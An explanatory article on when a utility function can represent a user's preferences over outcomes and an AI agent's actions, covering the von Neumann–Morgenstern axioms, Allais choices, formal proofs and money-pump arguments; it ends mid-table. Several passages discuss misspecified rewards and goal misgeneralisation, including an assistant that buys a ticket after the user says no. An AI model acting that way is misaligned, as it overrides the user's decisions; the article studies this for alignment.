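# When a utility function can represent a user's preferences about the world and about an agent's actions

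## What does it mean for a utility function to represent a user's preferences?

A utility function assigns a number to each thing a person might end up with, with higher numbers for the things the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people buy, and philosophers use them to work out what rational choice requires. In AI, developers often use one to instruct a system, called the agent, that picks actions on behalf of a person, called the user. The agent takes the action that leads to the highest number. This makes sense only if the numbers match what the user wants, and some patterns of preference can't be matched by any assignment of numbers.

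The word "utility" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians thought of it as a sensation, roughly the amount of pleasure in an experience, and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he wanted social scientists to start from people's comparisons instead. On the modern view, preference is basic, and utility is a number that theorists construct to match it. It measures how much someone wants an outcome, for whatever reason. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, notes on decision theory, gives the example of a soldier who intentionally chooses a painful death to save her comrades. The outcome in which she dies and they live has the higher utility for her, although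 it brings her neither pleasure nor welfare.

### Preferences and what they rank

A preference is a person's comparison of two options. Someone weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if they either like A better or are indifferent between the two. The other relations follow from this one. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both hold. (If neither holds, the person has a preferential gap, which is a different thing from indifference.)

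The options can be world states, actions or histories. A world state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent does. A history is a sequence of world states and agent actions from start to finish. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) writes a finite history as $(s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$ and calls it a trajectory. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead defines a history as the sequence of actions the agent has taken and observations it has received so far. This definition leaves out anything the agent never observes. The user may well care about such things, so a history made of states is better for describing the user's preferences.

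"Outcome" here means whatever the preferences rank, which may be a world state, a history or something in between. How outcomes are described can determine whether a utility function fits someone's preferences. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If the outcomes are just mugs, no utility function fits her, because the two mugs were equally good in the shop and so she should prefer the blue mug plus £1. If the outcomes also include whether she has given up something that was already hers, her behaviour is consistent. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adopts the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that the description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent", where the agent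 is the person who has the preferences.

An agent usually chooses a lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each, because chance affects the outcome of its actions. Its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) and the environment's responses together determine how likely each history is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore treats a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories. It assumes that preferences among policies agree with preferences among the distributions those policies produce.

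### A travel assistant

Suppose a user has a software assistant that books travel. For a certain trip the assistant buys either a train ticket (T) or a plane ticket (P), and before paying it either asks the user (A) or does not (N). Whenever it asks, the user says yes. That gives four histories, and the user ranks them

PA ≻ TN ≻ TA ≻ PN.

These preferences are ordinary. The user would like to fly, but the air fare is large and they consider spending that much their own decision, so the worst case is that the agent buys a plane ticket without asking. The train fare is small enough that asking for approval would only interrupt them.

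PA and PN end with the same ticket at the same price, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking because the assistant asked in one and not in the other. PA and TA involve the same conduct but different tickets. So the ranking depends partly on the world and partly on the assistant's conduct, and the two interact, because asking makes the plane histories better and the train histories worse.

The example assumes that this user wants to be asked for its own sake. A different user might want questions only because they catch wrong dates, and would be just as happy with a correct booking and no question. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple case in which a reward function, which gives an agent numbers to maximise as it goes along, slightly confuses what a person wants as an end with what they want as a means. An agent that optimises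 this reward function does very badly by the person's true goals. A bonus for asking would be the same kind of mistake if the user cared only about dates.

### The user's preferences, the agent's function and the agent's choices

The phrase "the agent's utility function" can blur the distinction between the user's preferences, the function that a developer writes or trains for the agent, and what the agent actually does. Analytics India Magazine reports that researchers at DeepMind call these the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour". Any of the three can differ from the others.

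Suppose the developer of the travel assistant awards one point for a plane ticket and one point for asking. PA then gets 2, PN and TA get 1 each, and TN gets 0. This function is consistent and represents the preferences of some possible user, but not this one, because it gives their second-best history the lowest number. This mistake is easy to make. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that for many tasks designers find it hard to express the nuances of their intentions in precise mathematical language. Leike and colleagues therefore propose learning the function from the user's feedback and then training the agent on the learned function. They state that this approach assumes a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.

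A utility function can fail to represent a user's preferences even when the user writes it. According to *Expectation Alignment* (2024), users choose a reward function that they think will produce the result they want when the agent maximises it, so their choice depends on their beliefs about the agent. The paper describes a supervisor who wants the agent to reach a safe end state but is confused about what some buttons do. The agent can reach that state, but no reward function that looks right to the supervisor would lead it there.

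*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an agent can fail even when its reward function is perfectly specified, because training may have instilled a different objective that produced the same behaviour during training. For example, suppose the travel assistant's developer uses the right numbers but trains it only on plane bookings. Asking was always correct in training, so the assistant may have learned to ask every time. If so, it asks on its first train booking, and the user gets TA instead of TN.

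Developers often infer preferences from what users choose, but choices also depend on beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who could still elope with Juliet and would prefer to, but takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson, would define preference by choice, and they can reply that Romeo does prefer death in their technical sense. The chapter answers that economists still need the ordinary notion of preference, because their own explanations (of why share prices move after an election, for example) combine beliefs with preferences about things nobody directly chooses. The ordinary notion also seems right for the assistant, since a user who clicks on "train" because the website wrongly showed the flight as full has not expressed a preference for trains.

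### Numbers that match a ranking

For outcomes that come about for certain, the definition of "represents" is short. A function $u$ represents a person's preferences if, for every pair of outcomes A and B,

- $u(A) > u(B)$ if and only if A ≻ B, and
- $u(A) = u(B)$ if and only if A ∼ B.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with preferred options in higher rows and options between which she is indifferent in the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Every such numbering is a utility function for her preferences. A banana's utility only records which row it is in, so it isn't the reason she prefers a banana to an apple.

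Here are two of the infinitely many functions that represent the travel user's ranking:

| History | Ticket | Asked before paying? | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | plane | yes | 4 | 100 |
| TN | train | no | 3 | 3 |
| TA | train | yes | 2 | 2 |
| PN | plane | no | 1 | −50 |

Some preferences cannot be represented by any utility function. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A function $u$ that represented these preferences would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

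1. A ≻ B and B ≻ C require $u(A) > u(B) > u(C)$, and therefore $u(A) > u(C)$.
2. C ≻ A requires $u(C) > u(A)$, which contradicts line 1, so there is no such function.

The proof still works if only one step is strict and the person is indifferent at the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Someone who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but prefer the first cup to the last. A utility function would have to assign all 1,000 cups the same number because of the indifference between neighbours, but also assign the first cup a higher number than the last.

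A preference cycle is also a problem for an agent that has to act. Hibbard (2015) observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent that must choose among three options in a cycle may not prefer any of them to both of the others.

### Three senses of "well-defined"

Someone who asks whether a user's utility function is well-defined may be asking whether a function exists, whether it is unique enough to guide choice, or whether it covers every outcome the agent can bring about. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

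No utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle, but the table above shows that one exists for the travel user. When there are finitely many outcomes and each is certain, a utility function exists whenever the user can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive. Preferences among lotteries have to meet further conditions.

The lack of a unique utility function matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. If the assistant knows exactly where each action leads, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are interchangeable, since both give PA the highest utility. Suppose instead that a software fault makes the assistant skip its question on half of all plane bookings. Trying for the plane is then a lottery with equal chances of PA and PN, and the alternative is to buy the train ticket without asking, which gives TN for certain. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected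 utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. With $u_1$, the lottery has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, less than the 3 for TN, so the assistant buys the train ticket. With $u_2$, it has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−50) = 25, more than the 3 for TN, so the assistant tries for the plane. Both functions correctly represent the ranking of the four histories, but that ranking does not contain enough information to settle this choice.

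A ranking doesn't show how strongly the user feels about each step in it, but the user's attitudes to gambles can. Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, their method lets us choose two of the numbers, just as the designer of a temperature scale can choose the numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water. Suppose we set $u(\text{PN}) = 0$ and $u(\text{PA}) = 1$. We then offer the user a choice between TN for certain and a lottery that gives PA with probability $p$ and PN otherwise, and adjust $p$ until the user is indifferent. If that happens at $p = 0.7$, then $u(\text{TN}) = 0.7$. The faulty plane booking is worth 0.5, so the train is better for this user.

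The utility function $u$ is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Replacing $u$ with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, changes only the zero and unit, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and preserves the order of expected utilities. The assistant does not need a more specific $u$, so it does not matter whether TN has utility 0.7 or 70, or whether one history has "twice" the utility of another.

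Defining a utility function over every possible outcome is easy in theory. Hibbard equates outcomes with complete records of what the agent did and observed, and defines utility for every such record, so the function covers everything the agent can observe. But an assistant with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step can generate ten billion different records in five steps, far more than any user has ranked. A developer or a learning algorithm therefore has to extrapolate from a few cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that when reward functions are inferred from behaviour, two functions can fit everything observed so far and still not be equivalent.

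The travel user's four histories don't cover every case. For example, they leave out the history in which the assistant asks about the plane ticket, the user says no, and the assistant buys it anyway. A developer who records only the ticket and whether the assistant asked before paying will classify that history as PA, which has the highest number.

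## Which conditions must preferences meet for a utility function to exist?

A ranking of the four histories is enough when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, the assistant needs to give each history a number so that the probability-weighted averages of these numbers also match the user's preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences meet four conditions, often called axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, also apply to rankings of outcomes that are certain.

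### The four conditions

The outcomes form a finite set, here the four histories PA, TN, TA and PN. A lottery $p$ gives each outcome $x$ a probability $p(x)$. A certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1.

Mixing two lotteries $p$ and $r$ makes another lottery. If $\alpha$ is a probability, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ is the lottery in which the user faces $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise.

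The conditions apply to all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$:

- Completeness: $p ≽ q$ or $q ≽ p$. The user can compare any two lotteries, though the result may be indifference.
- Transitivity: if $p ≽ q$ and $q ≽ r$, then $p ≽ r$.
- Independence: for every $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1, $p ≽ q$ if and only if $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r ≽ \alpha q + (1-\alpha)r$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
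- Continuity: if $p ≻ q ≻ r$, there are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r ≻ q ≻ \beta p + (1-\beta)r$. A small enough chance of $r$ does not spoil $p$, and a small enough chance of $p$ does not redeem $r$.

The theorem is that a user's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

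$$p ≽ q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery.

Independence is the least familiar condition, so here is an example. The user prefers TN to TA. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault will make the assistant buy the plane ticket without asking (PN), whichever instruction the user gives. If there is no fault, the user gets TN or TA as before. Independence therefore requires the user to prefer a 70% chance of TN and a 30% chance of PN to a 70% chance of TA and a 30% chance of PN.

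The definition of a lottery also assumes that the user cares only about the final probability of each outcome. If a user also cares about how the chances arise, for example because they enjoy suspense, lotteries leave out that preference unless the outcomes include the suspense.

Completeness is also demanding, because even two outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability, and the user has to be able to compare all of them. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* separates "structure axioms" such as completeness, which provide a rich enough set of comparisons to prove that a utility function exists, from "coherence axioms" such as transitivity and independence, which constrain how comparisons fit together.

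### Building the function for the travel user

The proof that a utility function exists uses the method already described for TN. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof for any finite set of outcomes. The example below applies it to the travel user, whose answers from here on are 0.8 for TN, replacing the illustrative 0.7 given earlier, and 0.6 for TA.

1. Find the best and worst histories. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite list has both, and for this user they are PA and PN. Set $u(\text{PA}) = 1$ and $u(\text{PN}) = 0$. (If the user were indifferent among all four histories, each could get 0 and there would be nothing left to do.)

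2. Find a gamble that is exactly as good as TN. Write $G(p)$ for the gamble that gives PA with probability $p$ and PN otherwise. It describes a plane booking by an assistant that asks with probability $p$ and otherwise just pays. The user is indifferent between TN and $G(0.8)$, so $u(\text{TN}) = 0.8$.

3. Do the same for TA. The user is indifferent between TA and $G(0.6)$, so $u(\text{TA}) = 0.6$.

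Steps 2 and 3 assume that the user is indifferent at exactly one probability. There can't be more than one, because independence implies that a higher chance of PA always makes the gamble better. For example, $G(0.8)$ and $G(0.6)$ both contain a 60% chance of PA and a 20% chance of PN. They differ only in the remaining 20%, which goes to PA in $G(0.8)$ and to PN in $G(0.6)$. Since PA ≻ PN, independence implies that $G(0.8)$ is the better gamble.

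Continuity and completeness guarantee that this probability exists. $G(1)$ is PA, which is better than TN, and $G(0)$ is PN, which is worse. So there is a threshold $p^*$ below which the gambles are worse than TN and above which they are better. If $G(p^*)$ were better than TN, then by continuity we could mix in a small chance of PN and still have something better than TN. But the mixture's probability of PA would be below $p^*$, so it would have to be worse than TN. If $G(p^*)$ were worse than TN, we could similarly mix in a small chance of PA and still have something worse than TN, but the mixture's probability of PA would be above $p^*$, so it would have to be better. By completeness, the user must then be indifferent between $G(p^*)$ and TN.

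The developer can now use the numbers to predict preferences that nobody has asked the user about. For example, the developer can predict whether the user would prefer TA, where the assistant interrupts them about a train ticket, to the lottery ½TN + ½PN, where the assistant never asks and is equally likely to buy either ticket.

1. The user is indifferent between TN and $G(0.8)$. By independence, they are also indifferent between ½TN + ½PN and ½$G(0.8)$ + ½PN.
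2. The latter gives PA with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and PN otherwise, so it is $G(0.4)$.
3. $G(0.6)$ is better than $G(0.4)$, because it has a higher chance of PA.
4. The user is indifferent between TA and $G(0.6)$. By transitivity, they prefer TA to ½TN + ½PN.

Averaging the utilities gives the same answer faster, since TA has a utility of 0.6 and the even gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. This works for every lottery because we can replace each outcome $x$ with an equally good gamble between PA and PN, which makes the total probability of PA $\sum_x p(x)u(x)$. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of PA in the gamble between PA and PN that is exactly as good as the lottery. An assistant that picked one of the four histories at random would have an expected utility of (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.6, so the user would be indifferent between that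 assistant and TA.

The converse is easier to prove. If some function's expected value represents the user's preferences, then those preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Independence holds because the expected utility of $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ is $\alpha$ times that of $p$ plus $(1-\alpha)$ times that of $r$. When we compare this with the same mixture of $q$ and $r$, the terms for $r$ cancel, and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves a comparison of $p$ with $q$. Continuity holds because a small enough change in probability changes a weighted average by as little as we like.

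### What the numbers leave open

The choice of 1 for PA and 0 for PN was free, but the construction leaves no other freedom. Let $v$ be any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences. The user is indifferent between TN and $G(0.8)$, so $v$ must satisfy

$$v(\text{TN}) = 0.8\,v(\text{PA}) + 0.2\,v(\text{PN}),$$

and similarly for TA with 0.6 and 0.4. In general, $v(x) = a\,u(x) + b$, where $a = v(\text{PA}) - v(\text{PN})$, which is positive, and $b = v(\text{PN})$. This is the uniqueness part of the theorem.

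For example, if a developer sets PA to 100 and PN to −50, then TN must be 70 and TA must be 40. The function $u_2$ in the earlier table has the same values for PA and PN but gives TN 3 and TA 2, so it ranks many gambles differently than this user does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes from measurement theory the rule that a feature of the numbers is meaningful if every allowable change of scale preserves it. Only the order is meaningful on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where a higher number just means that one mineral can scratch another. Lengths also have meaningful ratios, since a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is twice as long in centimetres. Utilities carry more information than Mohs numbers because we can compare the sizes of the gaps between them, but less than lengths because the ratio of one utility to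 another is not meaningful. The gap between PA and TN equals the gap between TN and TA (0.2 on one scale, 30 on the other), and the gap between TA and PN is three times as large on both.

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. PN has a utility of 0 on one scale and −50 on the other, so a negative utility doesn't show that an outcome is bad in any absolute sense.

Comparing utilities between people is also meaningless without further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two people with exactly the same preferences among holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, including gambles on them. Both prefer Cardiff, but one could be thrilled to go there while the other considers it the best of three bad options. Their utility functions can't represent this difference, since both functions come from the same preferences.

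This causes a problem for an assistant that books for two colleagues travelling together. Suppose that PA and TN have utilities of 1 and 0.8 for Ana, and 0.7 and 1 for Ben. The totals are 1.7 for PA and 1.8 for TN, so the assistant would choose the train. But utilities of 10 and 8 represent Ana's preferences equally well. With those numbers, the totals are 10.7 for PA and 9 for TN, so the assistant would choose the plane, even though neither traveller's preferences have changed. To add their utilities, the developer has to decide how Ana's scale relates to Ben's, which the theorem doesn't specify.

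### When one condition fails

The theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a user whose preferences violate any one of them has no utility function of this kind. Which condition fails determines what other representation, if any, is still possible.

Suppose the user can't settle on a utility of 0.8 for TN. They are sure that TN is better than $G(0.7)$ and worse than $G(0.85)$, but they have no view on how it compares with the gambles in between, and raising the chance of PA from 0.80 to 0.81 doesn't change that. This is a preferential gap, so completeness fails. Any single utility for TN would imply a comparison the user hasn't made. For example, 0.8 implies that they are indifferent between TN and $G(0.8)$, and they are not. A set of utility functions may represent these preferences better than a single function, if the agent treats a comparison as settled only when all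 the functions agree.

Without transitivity, preferences can form a cycle even when the outcomes involve no chance. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes someone who compares cars by whichever feature stands out, using speed for A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C. There may then be no best or worst car to fix the ends of the scale. Even where the scale exists, we can no longer use answers such as 0.8 and 0.6 to predict other preferences, because deriving the preference for TA over ½TN + ½PN from them required transitivity.

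Continuity fails for a stricter user who wants above all to minimise the probability of PN, and compares the other histories only to break ties. For any $p$ below 1, this user prefers TN to $G(p)$, because TN carries no risk of an unapproved air fare. So $u(\text{TN})$ would have to be greater than every number below 1, and therefore at least 1. But the user also prefers PA to TN, which requires $u(\text{TN})$ to be less than 1, so no value of $u(\text{TN})$ works. These preferences are still complete and transitive and satisfy independence, and an agent could follow them by using one function that assigns 0 to PN and 1 to everything else, then a second function to break ties. In practice the tie-breaker would hardly ever matter if every action carried at least a slightly different risk of PN.

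If only independence fails, the user can still rank every lottery and may be able to score each one, but the scores are not probability-weighted averages of fixed numbers for the outcomes. The best-known example of such preferences comes from the economist Maurice Allais.

### The Allais choices

Here are four gambles for amounts of money:

| Gamble | Chance of $5m | Chance of $1m | Chance of nothing |
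|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10/11 | 0 | 1/11 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer A to B because they value a certain million more than a good chance of five million. Many of the same people prefer D to C because the chances of winning are almost equal and D has the larger prize.

Each choice makes sense by itself. Preferring A to B shows only caution, and expected utility theory allows for caution about money because the fifth million may add less utility than the first. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces this idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing.

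C is an 11% chance of playing A and an 89% chance of nothing. D is an 11% chance of playing B and an 89% chance of nothing, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D, so preferring A to B and D to C violates independence.

The same contradiction appears if we look for a utility function. We can choose two of its values, so let $u(\$0) = 0$ and $u(\$5\text{m}) = 1$, and write $x$ for $u(\$1\text{m})$.

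1. A ≻ B requires $x > 10/11$.
2. D ≻ C requires $0.10 > 0.11x$, and therefore $x < 10/11$.

No value of $x$ satisfies both inequalities, however cautious the person is. (Allais's own version of the first choice, from 1953, adds an 89% chance of $1m to both options instead of an 89% chance of nothing to neither. Independence treats the two versions alike.)

A person with this pattern of choices can still have a ranking. Suppose they value a chance $p$ of a single prize at $(p + p^2)/2$ times the prize's value, which discounts anything short of certainty, and that $1m has a value of 0.88 on the scale where $5m has 1. Then A scores 0.88 and B about 0.868, while C scores about 0.0537 and D scores 0.055. They therefore choose A over B and D over C, and because they rank options by score, their preferences never form a cycle. But an agent that acted for them by averaging utilities would get at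 least one of the two choices wrong, unless it treated both choices as ties.

The argument also assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome in every gamble. Someone who wins nothing with B has passed up a certain million, and may find that worse than winning nothing with D. If we count these as different outcomes, B and D no longer share a prize as the argument requires, and there is no violation.

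### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants are programs that check a proof line by line. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. In May 2025, Li used another, Lean 4, to prove existence and uniqueness for finitely many outcomes. Li splits independence into a rule for strict preference and a rule for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual two-way condition. For the converse of the theorem, Li checks that expected utility satisfies independence.

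However, Li's version of continuity is too strong. It applies whenever $p ≽ q ≽ r$ and $p ≻ r$, including when $q$ is $p$ itself. In that case, it requires some mixture of $p$ with the worse lottery $r$ to be strictly better than $p$, but independence requires $p$ to be better than every such mixture. No one who strictly prefers anything to anything else can satisfy both, so Li's existence theorem applies only to people who are indifferent among all outcomes. The standard condition avoids this by applying only when $p ≻ q ≻ r$, though Li's proof would need rechecking with that change. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms someone enters, but not that those are the axioms they meant.

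Li also applies the formalisation to AI systems that learn reward functions from people's comparisons, but this part offers little support for using such functions. Li assumes as an axiom that a learned model's preferences are complete and transitive, and the routine meant to construct a utility function from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker--Debreu--Koopmans* (2026) verifies a theorem about a different kind of representation, in which a bundle's utility is the sum of its parts' utilities.

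### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem shows that if preferences meet the four conditions, an expected utility function represents them. It does not show that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that they ought to. Someone whose preferences follow the Allais pattern can accept the proof and still conclude that independence is a bad rule.

The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out what it would take to get from the theorem to a claim about rationality. The argument has three premises. "Representability" is the mathematical result that preferences satisfying the axioms have a representation by expected utility. The "Rationality Condition" is that the axioms are requirements of rational preference. The "Reality Condition" is that someone whose preferences have such a representation really does have those utilities and really does prefer whatever has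 higher expected utility. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's establish only Representability, and philosophers dispute both of the other premises. (Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey have versions that don't take the probabilities as given, but these leave the same gap.)

The objection to the Reality Condition is that one set of preferences can have several representations. The philosopher Lyle Zynda and others point out that if we can describe someone as maximising expected utility, we can also describe them as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. So even if the expected utility description fits the person's preferences, that alone doesn't show it is true. This may not matter much for the travel assistant, since a developer who only wants to predict the user's choices can use any description that fits.

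When a user has preferential gaps, whether they have a utility function may depend on what a utility function is. Wedgwood distinguishes two views. On the "formalist" view, a utility function is only a way of writing down a ranking, so a user with gaps in their ranking has no single utility function. On the "realist" view, how strongly someone prefers one thing to another is a psychological fact, and the ranking is evidence of it. A user with gaps might then have a utility function, though the theorem couldn't be used to prove it. If the user has no answer between 0.7 and 0.85, there is no right number for TN on the formalist view, but a developer who takes the realist view has some reason to keep looking for one.

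The conditions also don't determine which outcomes a user should prefer. A user who ranked PN first and PA last, and chose between gambles accordingly, would satisfy all four. So would the preferences represented by the developer's function that gave TN the lowest score. The theorem doesn't show that the travel user should obey independence or fill in the gaps in their ranking, so anyone who thinks they should needs a separate argument.

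## Why would it be irrational to break these conditions?

The best-known argument for obeying the conditions is that a clever trader could take money from anyone who breaks them. People have used it to support quite different claims:

- A person ought to satisfy the conditions.
- A capable AI system will satisfy them.
- A developer needs a user's preferences to satisfy them in order to write down a utility function.

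Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already proves the claim about developers, as long as the agent will maximise the function's expected value.

Hypothetical situations can support the claim about what people ought to do. If someone's preferences would lead them to do something plainly foolish in a possible situation, that may be enough to show that the preferences are flawed, even if the situation never comes up. The claim about AI systems is a prediction, so it depends on how often such situations arise and on whether training, or the system's changes to itself, would remove the preferences that cause trouble in them.

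### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to a person with certain preferences, that leaves them worse off by their own lights. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a story about a university dean who has three contracts on his desk:

- A: full professor at $5,000
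- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first has a grander title and pays only a little less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap.

1. She pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. She pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. She pays $20 to swap B for A.

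She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

Each of her comparisons is easy to sympathise with, and cycles can also come from a respectable procedure, such as majority rule in Gustafsson's example. Suppose the travel assistant books for three colleagues and follows the majority. The first ranks train over plane over coach, the second plane over coach over train, and the third coach over train over plane. Two of the three prefer the train to the plane, two prefer the plane to the coach, and two prefer the coach to the train. An assistant that followed each majority in turn could keep rebooking, paying a fee each time, until the money ran out.

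The candidate could avoid the loss by refusing to pay for any swap. Gustafsson replies that if she prefers C to A, she must prefer it by some margin, so she would pay some fee, perhaps a tiny one. The fee can be money or anything else she would rather keep, such as time.

### Someone who sees the trades coming

The candidate lost $60 because she considered each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that refusing one ends the negotiation, she can reason backwards and avoid paying for something she could have kept for free. At the third offer she would swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave her with A after paying $60. She would rather keep C after paying $20, so she refuses the second offer. She still accepts the first, because she prefers C to A even after the fee. If the dean had planned a fourth swap (A for C again), the same reasoning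 would lead her to refuse the first offer.

This is a good objection to the simple pump, because being outwitted by someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. Philosophers have looked for pumps that work on people who know the whole plan. Wlodek Rabinowicz presented one in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). In the version that Gustafsson describes, the trader repeats any offer that the victim refuses, up to three offers in all, and a victim who reasons backwards accepts all three. But her reasoning depends on predicting what she would do after an irrational refusal, and someone who has just acted irrationally has less reason to expect to be rational next time.

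Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by having every accepted offer end the game. In the dean's office, their pump would go like this. The candidate holds A, and the dean announces three offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

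If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with a $20 fee. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays the fee. She has paid $20 for the contract she already had, even though she knew everything the dean knew.

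The argument needs her to be rational, and to trust herself to be rational, only at points she can reach without making a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without a mistake. She would take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So if she can reach the second offer without a mistake, the rational choice there is to take B. But then refusing to pay the $20 would have been a mistake, because A with the fee is better than B, so the only choice that isn't a mistake is to pay.

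Gustafsson adds more rounds until someone with cyclic preferences has paid over $1,000,000. This assumes that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change how that person ranks the options.

Paying was arguably the candidate's best move, because she couldn't make her later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice was reasonable given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because their cycle is why she can't count on keeping A.

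The philosopher Arif Ahmed offers a different defence, suggesting that people with cyclic preferences could follow a rule of self-regulation: where possible, avoid any option that may lead to a result you would never pick from the full list. The candidate would never pick A with a $20 fee, because plain A is also on the list, so under the rule she should refuse. Gustafsson answers that the argument from mistakes still applies to her, so her refusal is irrational. Ahmed points out that she still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson sets this aside because he is asking only what rationality requires, but it matters a good deal for the prediction that incoherent AI systems will lose resources and that training will correct them. A system that reliably keeps its resources is under no such pressure, even if its reasoning is irrational.

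So the money pump gives people a strong reason to avoid strict cycles of preference. Whether someone could want to go round the cycle for its own sake depends on what counts as an outcome. But the theorem's transitivity condition also covers weak preference, and Gustafsson's argument for that condition assumes completeness.

### Planning one thing and doing another

The money pump against violations of independence uses a two-stage choice. In the Allais gambles, A is $1m for certain and B is a 10/11 chance of $5m. C is an 11% chance of playing A, and D is an 11% chance of playing B. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C violates independence.

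She enters a draw with an 11% chance of winning. If she loses, she gets nothing. If she wins, she chooses between A and B. Before the draw, a plan to choose A amounts to C, and a plan to choose B amounts to D. She prefers D, so she plans to choose B. Once she wins, her options are a certain million (A) and a gamble that could leave her with nothing (B), so she abandons her plan and chooses A.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, turns this kind of reversal into a money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), with slightly different odds. A switch, initially set to A, determines which gamble a player will get if she wins the draw. Before the draw, she pays a cent to move it to B. If she wins, she pays another cent to move it back, so she has spent two cents to get the gamble she would have got by leaving the switch alone. If she loses the draw, she is still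 a cent poorer.

Foresight blocks this pump too. If she knows that she will move the switch back, she won't pay to move it in the first place. Gustafsson's version works on someone who knows this about herself. She starts with gamble B as the prize if she wins the draw. Before the draw, a trader offers to lock in B for a small fee. If she declines and then wins, the trader will offer to swap B for A at no charge. She can end up in three ways:

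| Before the draw | If she wins | What this amounts to |
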